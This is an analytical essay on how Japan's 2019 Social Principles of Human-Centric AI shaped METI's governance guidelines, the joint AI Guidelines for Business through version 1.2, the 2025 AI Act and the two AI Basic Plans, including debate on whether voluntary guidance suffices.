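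Eleven of the 21 targets belong to **system design**, which covers the company's management system as well as its technology. The central task is a gap analysis, in which staff compare an AI system with the company's goals and decide whether harm from any gaps is acceptable. METI says people outside the project should take part. In one of its examples, a large company has an ethics committee review every project. In another, a company that builds custom AI systems discovers a risk late in a project and has to pay part of the redesign cost. The remaining design targets cover staff training, sharing information between companies, and preparing for accidents.

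During **operation** (METI's heading is "implementation"), the company keeps records, monitors its systems and prepares to explain them to outsiders. It should also consider publishing information about its AI governance. People who did not design or run the management system then carry out the **evaluation**. The company should also consider asking for outside opinions, including those of consumers and labour unions. This gives unions a possible role, though they had none in drafting the principles. Finally, the company returns to the first step for **renewed analysis**.

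METI took this sequence from its study group's second report, and an appendix to the guidelines explains the underlying idea of agile governance. The appendix argues that no organisation should fix its goals and procedures in advance, because technology and society change unpredictably. METI (2021) had set three aims for this work: governance should encourage innovation, control its risks and use new technology. According to METI, the final version of the second report came out on 30 July 2021, three weeks after the first guidelines. But a draft had been public since February.

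The six steps form two loops. In the first, a company that finds it is missing its goals redesigns its management system and tries again. In the second, a company whose circumstances have changed reconsiders the goals themselves. For example, if a shop's demand forecasts become less accurate because its customers have changed, it would retrain the forecasting system as part of the first loop. If it then wants to use the same data to set individual prices, it should reconsider public acceptance and its own policy as part of the second. METI asked companies to repeat the analysis "in a timely manner" but did not specify an interval.

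#### From a principle to a check

Most of the guidelines' practical detail is in the appendix on gap analysis, which lists questions for developers and operators in order from planning to daily use. To see how detailed the questions are under the principle of fairness, accountability and transparency, suppose a software company is building a system to help a bank decide who gets a loan.

At the planning stage, the developer would look for past incidents of unfairness in similar systems and check whether some likely applicants already face discrimination in that country. Where possible, it would choose a numerical measure of fairness, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups, and decide what range society would accept. It could then add a warning for results outside that range.

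Past lending records may accurately reproduce past discrimination, and METI suggested avoiding data that could entrench it "even at the cost of the reproducibility of the real world". Once the system runs, the developer would vary applicants' attributes independently to see how much each affects the result. It would discuss with the bank whether the results could entrench discrimination, and the bank would make sure it understood the warnings.

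For transparency, the developer would work out which results it can explain in terms people understand, and tell the bank which ones it can't. It could also offer a less accurate system that is easier to explain. The bank would use the system only where its results can be explained, check whether it could explain any result on request, and give applicants a contact point. It would also tell them that it used AI, unless that was already obvious. Records of the gap analysis would let the company show what it had checked, which is close to Sudoh's idea of accountability as opening one's books.

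This is much more than the Social Principles offered. A programmer could act on most of these questions, and a manager could ask to see the answers. But the company still chooses the measure and the acceptable range, and that choice can matter a lot. METI cited work by Fujitsu which found that AI loan screening differed between Japan, the United States and Britain according to what each considered fair. METI also warned companies against stopping a project simply because they had found a gap. A bank could therefore complete the whole analysis and keep using a system that many people would regard as discriminatory, as long as it judged the harm acceptable and broke no law.

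### How much comes from the Social Principles

*AI Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes METI's guidelines as summarising what to do to put the Social Principles into practice. That description is only partly accurate when the seven principles are considered one by one.

| Principle | What METI gives companies to work with | What it leaves largely aside |
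|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | Ways for people to regain control, stop using a system or avoid relying on it too much | Constitutional and international rights as a test |
| Education and literacy | Staff training and explanations suited to users | Schools, universities and lifelong learning |
| Privacy | Limits on collecting data, real choice for the people concerned, and the ability to delete data | The government's own use of personal data |
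| Security | Checks for intrusion, malicious data and abnormal inputs | Society's dependence on a few AI systems |
| Fair competition | A reminder to respect the principle when sharing information | Dominant companies and concentrated wealth |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Tests for bias, explanations, records and contact points | A common standard of what is fair |
| Innovation | Some methods for reliable testing | Research cooperation and reform of regulations |

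METI's expert group explained part of this selection by pointing out that the Social Principles leave companies to follow their own principles. The group inferred that company principles did not have to cover all seven Social Principles, and that fair competition and innovation were mainly tasks for the state. This is a fair reading of the adopted text. However, the experts admitted that Japan had made little progress on rules for the government's own use of AI. The state bodies that the Social Principles chiefly addressed had nothing comparable to METI's detailed guidance for companies.

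METI took its method from existing work. The six steps come from agile governance, and METI used an OECD framework for classifying AI systems to organize the gap analysis. The advice on sharing responsibility between companies draws on METI's contract guidelines, which predate the principles. METI called the result "guidelines of guidelines" because it distilled many Japanese and foreign documents.

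METI restored one proposal that the drafters had refused, JEITA's suggestion to leave room for human intervention. The gap analysis includes questions about whether people need a way to regain control of a system and whether the company can switch to a process without AI. This is very unlikely to have come from the text of the Social Principles. METI may have taken it from MIC's utilisation guidelines of August 2019, which also provided for human intervention where appropriate, or from the EU's list.

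The Social Principles therefore gave METI its goals and much of its authority, but not its method. A company that expects its systems to do little harm may follow the guidelines without adopting the principles as its goals.

### Does this answer the charge of ethics-washing?

Wright criticizes more than the absence of penalties in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, published in 2023, when all these documents were available. He thinks Japanese officials treat ethics as something to add after engineers have developed a technology, mainly to help the public accept it. He argues that they also use ethical principles to gain influence abroad, so publishing a text can count as a success whether or not companies change. In his view, officials also avoid dealing with existing discrimination by imagining a future society free of barriers.

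Wright draws on official documents from 2014 to 2023 and three interviews of about an hour each, held in 2021, with members of the committees that wrote the principles. One interviewee, who helped to draft MIC's guidelines, said that computer scientists and legal scholars disagreed about whether humans could control future AI. The committee therefore chose "an abstract and soft law approach" that everybody could accept. Wright also points to a government research programme launched in 2019 with the goal of freeing people from the limits of body and brain by 2050. All nine of its programme managers were Japanese men.

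This is good evidence of how the principles came to be vague and of the contrast between official language and official appointments, but evidence from three committee members cannot show whether businesses changed their practice. Wright's account of METI's work covers the Governance Innovation reports and the interim AI report but omits the Governance Guidelines, so his conclusion that Japan's approach "lacks mechanisms for practical implementation" is too strong. The guidelines' gap analysis is such a mechanism, at least on paper, and its questions about past incidents and existing discrimination concern present harms.

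The guidelines are a weaker answer to Wright's point about delaying regulation. METI produced them together with a report that advised against general binding rules and said companies might lack a reason to use the guidelines. The revised strategy's request for AI that the public would accept also fits Wright's view of what officials wanted from ethics. METI's practical examples cannot settle the matter because the companies in them are imaginary. To rebut the charge, METI would have needed to show that real companies had done the gap analysis and changed or abandoned systems as a result.

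## The principles in current policy, 2023 to 2026

The council that drafted the principles was still meeting on 21 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *令和4年度 第2回 人間中心のAI社会原則会議 議事要旨* (2022), members warned that foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks, had advanced rapidly since 2021. They said that anyone could now direct such a model with written instructions, without costly training, and that AI governance would have to take this into account. METI had written its Governance Guidelines before this change.

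### One set of guidelines in place of three

Japanese companies seeking official advice on AI at the time had three documents to consult: MIC's 2017 guidelines for developers, its 2019 guidelines for users, and METI's Governance Guidelines. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a panel advising the government, published a preliminary paper that called for "guardrails" against AI's risks while promoting its development and use, according to METI official Yusuke Iino's *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (2024). MIC and METI then merged and updated the three documents. They released a draft in December, took public comments early in 2024 and published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April, according to their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

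*AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (MIC and METI, 2024) explained that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, had made AI easy for many more people to use but had also created new risks, such as infringing intellectual property and spreading false information. The division between developers and users was also becoming harder to apply, since a company might adjust someone else's model, build a service on it and use that service in its own offices. The new guidelines therefore address developers, providers and business users, and one company may have all three roles. They also cover governments and municipalities, but not data providers, whom METI's Governance Guidelines had covered.

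The ministries present the Social Principles as the foundation of the new guidelines. They repeat the three values as "basic philosophies" and write that these "do not change despite significant technological evolution". The guidelines use the values to explain why a company should act, the principles to set out what it should do, and a long appendix to show how. The appendix includes a checklist, which the Social Principles lacked. The ministries cite the Social Principles on the lack of an agreed definition of AI, then define it as systems and software that learn from data. This is narrower than the Social Principles' "highly complex information systems in general".

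### From seven principles to ten

The full list of principles is in MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025). The ministries say they produced the list by "restructuring" the Social Principles in line with foreign texts, including the OECD's.

| Social Principles, 2019 | AI Guidelines for Business | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | Human-centric | Each company |
| Security | Safety; security | Each company |
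| Privacy | Privacy protection | Each company |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Fairness; transparency; accountability | Each company |
| Education and literacy | Education and literacy | Companies in cooperation with society |
| Fair competition | Fair competition | Companies in cooperation with society |
| Innovation | Innovation | Companies in cooperation with society |

Five principles therefore carry over, one becomes two and one becomes three. The contents changed more than the headings suggest.

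Under the safety principle, which is largely new, each company should prevent harm to people's lives, bodies, minds and property. It should check that outputs are accurate, keep illegal copies out of its training data and make sure people can control the system where necessary. The security principle now covers protection against tampering and attack, and no longer includes the 2019 warning about depending on a few systems.

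The ministries settled the drafters' argument over whether accountability means a duty to explain by separating accountability from transparency. They now put explanations and disclosure under transparency and define accountability as taking "actual and legal responsibilities for AI". A company should appoint a responsible person, keep records that let others trace decisions, and divide responsibility with its partners by contract.

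Under the fairness principle, companies should recognise that some bias is unavoidable and decide whether it is acceptable in view of human rights and cultural diversity. They should also consider having a person intervene so that AI does not make decisions alone. The drafting council had rejected similar wording from JEITA in February 2019.

The human-centric principle still refers to constitutional and international rights. It now also covers disinformation, systems that manipulate people's decisions or emotions, and the environmental impact of large models.

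The fair competition principle was weakened the most. The joint guidelines replace the 2019 ban on abusing a dominant position with a single sentence, in which companies are "expected to maintain the fair competitive environment". The innovation principle now also focuses less on the state. The 2019 text told the government to reform regulations, while the guidelines ask companies to share information and make their systems work with others. METI's experts had concluded in 2021 that competition and innovation were mainly the state's responsibility. The joint guidelines include both as principles again but give companies little to do about competition.

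### Later versions

Version 1.01 followed in November 2024 and version 1.1 on 28 March 2025. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) noted that version 1.1 added advice on training people to understand AI's limitations.

MIC and METI made larger changes in *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2*, dated 31 March 2026. They added definitions of an AI agent, which perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a goal, and of physical AI, which acts through machines such as robots. The three values and the division of the principles stayed the same.

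Most of the new advice is in the appendix. Because an AI agent may mistakenly order goods or delete files, the appendix advises companies to limit its access and have a person decide where serious harm is possible. MIC and METI also tell developers that when a language model gives grounds for a decision, it is only producing a plausible reason, not explaining its internal logic (*AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容*, 2026). This supports the drafters who doubted in 2018 that anyone could explain such systems intelligibly. The ministries also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the social ones, because whether an output is discriminatory depends on legal and ethical judgment.

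According to *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026), Version 1.2 was still the newest in August 2026. The ministries published the two main revisions a year apart, in March 2025 and March 2026, so it is probably still current in December.

### The AI Act and the two Basic Plans

Japan's first general law on AI, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, took full effect on 1 September 2025. One Asia Lawyers Group points out that only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, effectively addresses companies, and that no article carries a penalty. The Act mainly organises the government's own work. The prime minister heads an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters of all cabinet members, and the government must draw up an AI Basic Plan. The Cabinet based its plans on the Act's own basic principles, set out in Article 3, so the Social Principles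 are not the legal foundation of current policy.

On 19 December 2025 the Headquarters adopted a guideline under Article 13 of the Act. It covers everyone involved in AI and is meant to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts", according to MIC and METI. METI had taken the same approach since 2021, and the Act now gives it a basis in statute.

The Cabinet approved the first plan four days later. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) does cite the Social Principles. Under the first of the plan's own three principles, the government will "thoroughly promote innovation while mitigating risks" to realise them. The English translation credits the 2019 text to a different body from the one that adopted it, but the date shows which text is meant. The plan also repeats the idea of a human-centred society that respects individual dignity. However, the main problem it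 addresses is that Japan uses and invests in AI too little. Its stated goal is for Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a fuller version of the first Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan, with investment targets and institutional reforms, before the Cabinet had approved it, according to slides by the Cabinet Office of Japan. The Cabinet adopted this second plan on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) again cites the Social Principles in its first principle. It adds a principle of trying things first and learning from the results, and calls on all organisations to rethink their work around AI.

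This plan repeats several ideas from 2019 without mentioning the Social Principles, and gives some of them a new purpose. Diversity and inclusion, which in 2019 meant that different people could each pursue their own well-being, now appears in a passage on closing gaps in AI use between age groups and regions. The 2019 warning about dependence on a few systems is now part of "AI Sovereignty", under which Japan should avoid relying too heavily on any one country or company. This policy serves national security and industrial strength as much as public safety.

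The plan also takes up matters the drafters had avoided. The government will study which jobs AI replaces and which it complements. A footnote compares arrangements in which a person takes part in each task, supervises the process, or keeps the initiative throughout. The government also intends to advance AI in defence, whereas Ataka had proposed a ban on military use in 2018.

METI's influence is easier to see in the approach to risk. The second plan commits the government to "responsible agile governance", which combines legal measures, technical controls and management within organisations. "Agile governance" is METI's name for its own model, and the whole government now uses the term for its policy on AI risk.

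Society 5.0 is now less prominent in policy. Neither plan mentions it in the chapters on aims and principles, where the central phrase is now "Trustworthy AI". The AI Guidelines for Business still describe Society 5.0 as the vision that the Social Principles were meant to put into practice.

### Seven years without a revision

When drafting began, Izumi asked for a quick result that the government could revise later. Official documents record no revision. The 2026 guidelines and both Basic Plans cite the Social Principles by their original date, 29 March 2019, and mention no later version.

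This may change, because in the second plan the government promises to "examine the ideal form" of the Social Principles as society reorganises itself around AI, though it sets no deadline. The promise is in a part about human skills and judgment, separate from the measures on AI governance. This suggests that officials want to reconsider people's role in an AI society more than the duties of companies.

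It is unclear whether the drafting council still meets or will have any part in this. In December 2022 Sudoh expected its discussions to produce a paper on Japan's basic position on AI, but five months later the preliminary paper that led to the joint guidelines came from the AI Strategy Council instead. The second plan assigns expert advice to a newer panel, and the drafting council is not among the five working groups that the Cabinet Office of Japan listed as having helped to prepare the plan. Some of the council's members remain influential elsewhere. Sudoh is chair and Hirano is vice-chair of the MIC conference that approves changes to the AI Guidelines for Business, according to MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026).

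### Evidence of use

It is hard to establish how many companies follow the guidelines without published survey results that give a sample size and a rate of use. METI told the drafting council in December 2022 that it was surveying how widely companies used the Governance Guidelines, and why some did not. For version 1.2, the two ministries also drew on a business questionnaire that asked about use of the joint guidelines.

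Other evidence is mostly about large companies. The appendix now describes AI governance at real firms, a clear improvement on the imaginary examples METI used in 2021. For version 1.2, NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data updated their accounts, and IBM and Amazon Web Services added their own. IBM described the board that oversees its use of technology. The accounts show that these companies have committees and procedures. They are weaker evidence that the procedures have stopped a harmful project, because companies are unlikely to disclose their failures voluntarily.

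Smaller organisations seem to find the guidelines difficult. Members of the ministries' panels said the guidelines' growing length was a problem for small businesses and local governments that were just starting out. In response, METI prepared a beginner's guide and MIC prepared a chatbot that helps readers find the relevant passages.

Kitahama Partners' *The “AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)” for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026) describes the guidelines as increasingly a de facto standard in Japan. The law firm sells advice on AI risk, so it has some interest in saying so. But it argues plausibly that if a company neglects to analyse risks and its AI agent then causes an accident, the omission may help to establish liability under existing law. The guidelines could therefore influence court cases even though they are not binding.

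The government has also begun to use the joint guidelines itself. MIC and METI report that its May 2025 guideline on buying and using generative AI takes them into account, and that a handbook for local governments, revised in December 2025, refers to them. This partly fills the gap METI's experts had noticed in rules for the government's own use of AI. However, it is a weaker incentive for companies than the experts' suggestion of extra points in procurement for those that respected the principles.

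### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

MIC and METI still rely on METI's earlier argument that detailed laws are too slow and can hinder innovation. They add that Japan needs AI because its workforce is shrinking. A company that does too little may also lose business if the public disapproves. At a METI study group in March 2026, the opening speaker said that Japan's approach was attracting attention abroad for reconciling transparency and accountability with innovation, according to METI's *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026).

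Businesses also worry about penalties. The government had proposed surcharges, a kind of administrative fine, in a bill to amend the data protection law. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, objected in its comments on the draft second plan that it was unclear which cases the surcharges would cover, and that this could discourage legitimate activity. This is a good reason to define an offence clearly, but it doesn't show that penalties are wrong in themselves.

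The case that voluntary guidance is no longer enough is strongest for AI agents. Kitahama Partners note that there is no established view on whether a contract that an agent makes without permission binds the agent's user. They expect that companies will have to accept this uncertainty for now. A guide on civil liability for AI appeared in April 2026, but only legislation or the courts can give a binding answer to such a question.

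Members of METI's study group also found the guidelines too general. The security principle, for example, calls for "reasonable measures" given the technology of the time. Members suggested naming specific precautions, such as running an agent in an isolated environment, and explaining how people and agents should share responsibility. More detailed guidance could meet both requests, so neither is in itself an argument for a law.

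In the second plan, the government commits to reviewing its systems "proactively and continuously", including the AI Act itself, and One Asia Lawyers Group concludes that the present arrangement is transitional. Voluntary guidance still makes sense for technical precautions that may be out of date within a year. It is much less suited to deciding who compensates someone harmed by an AI agent, because that person never agreed to the company's view of acceptable risk.
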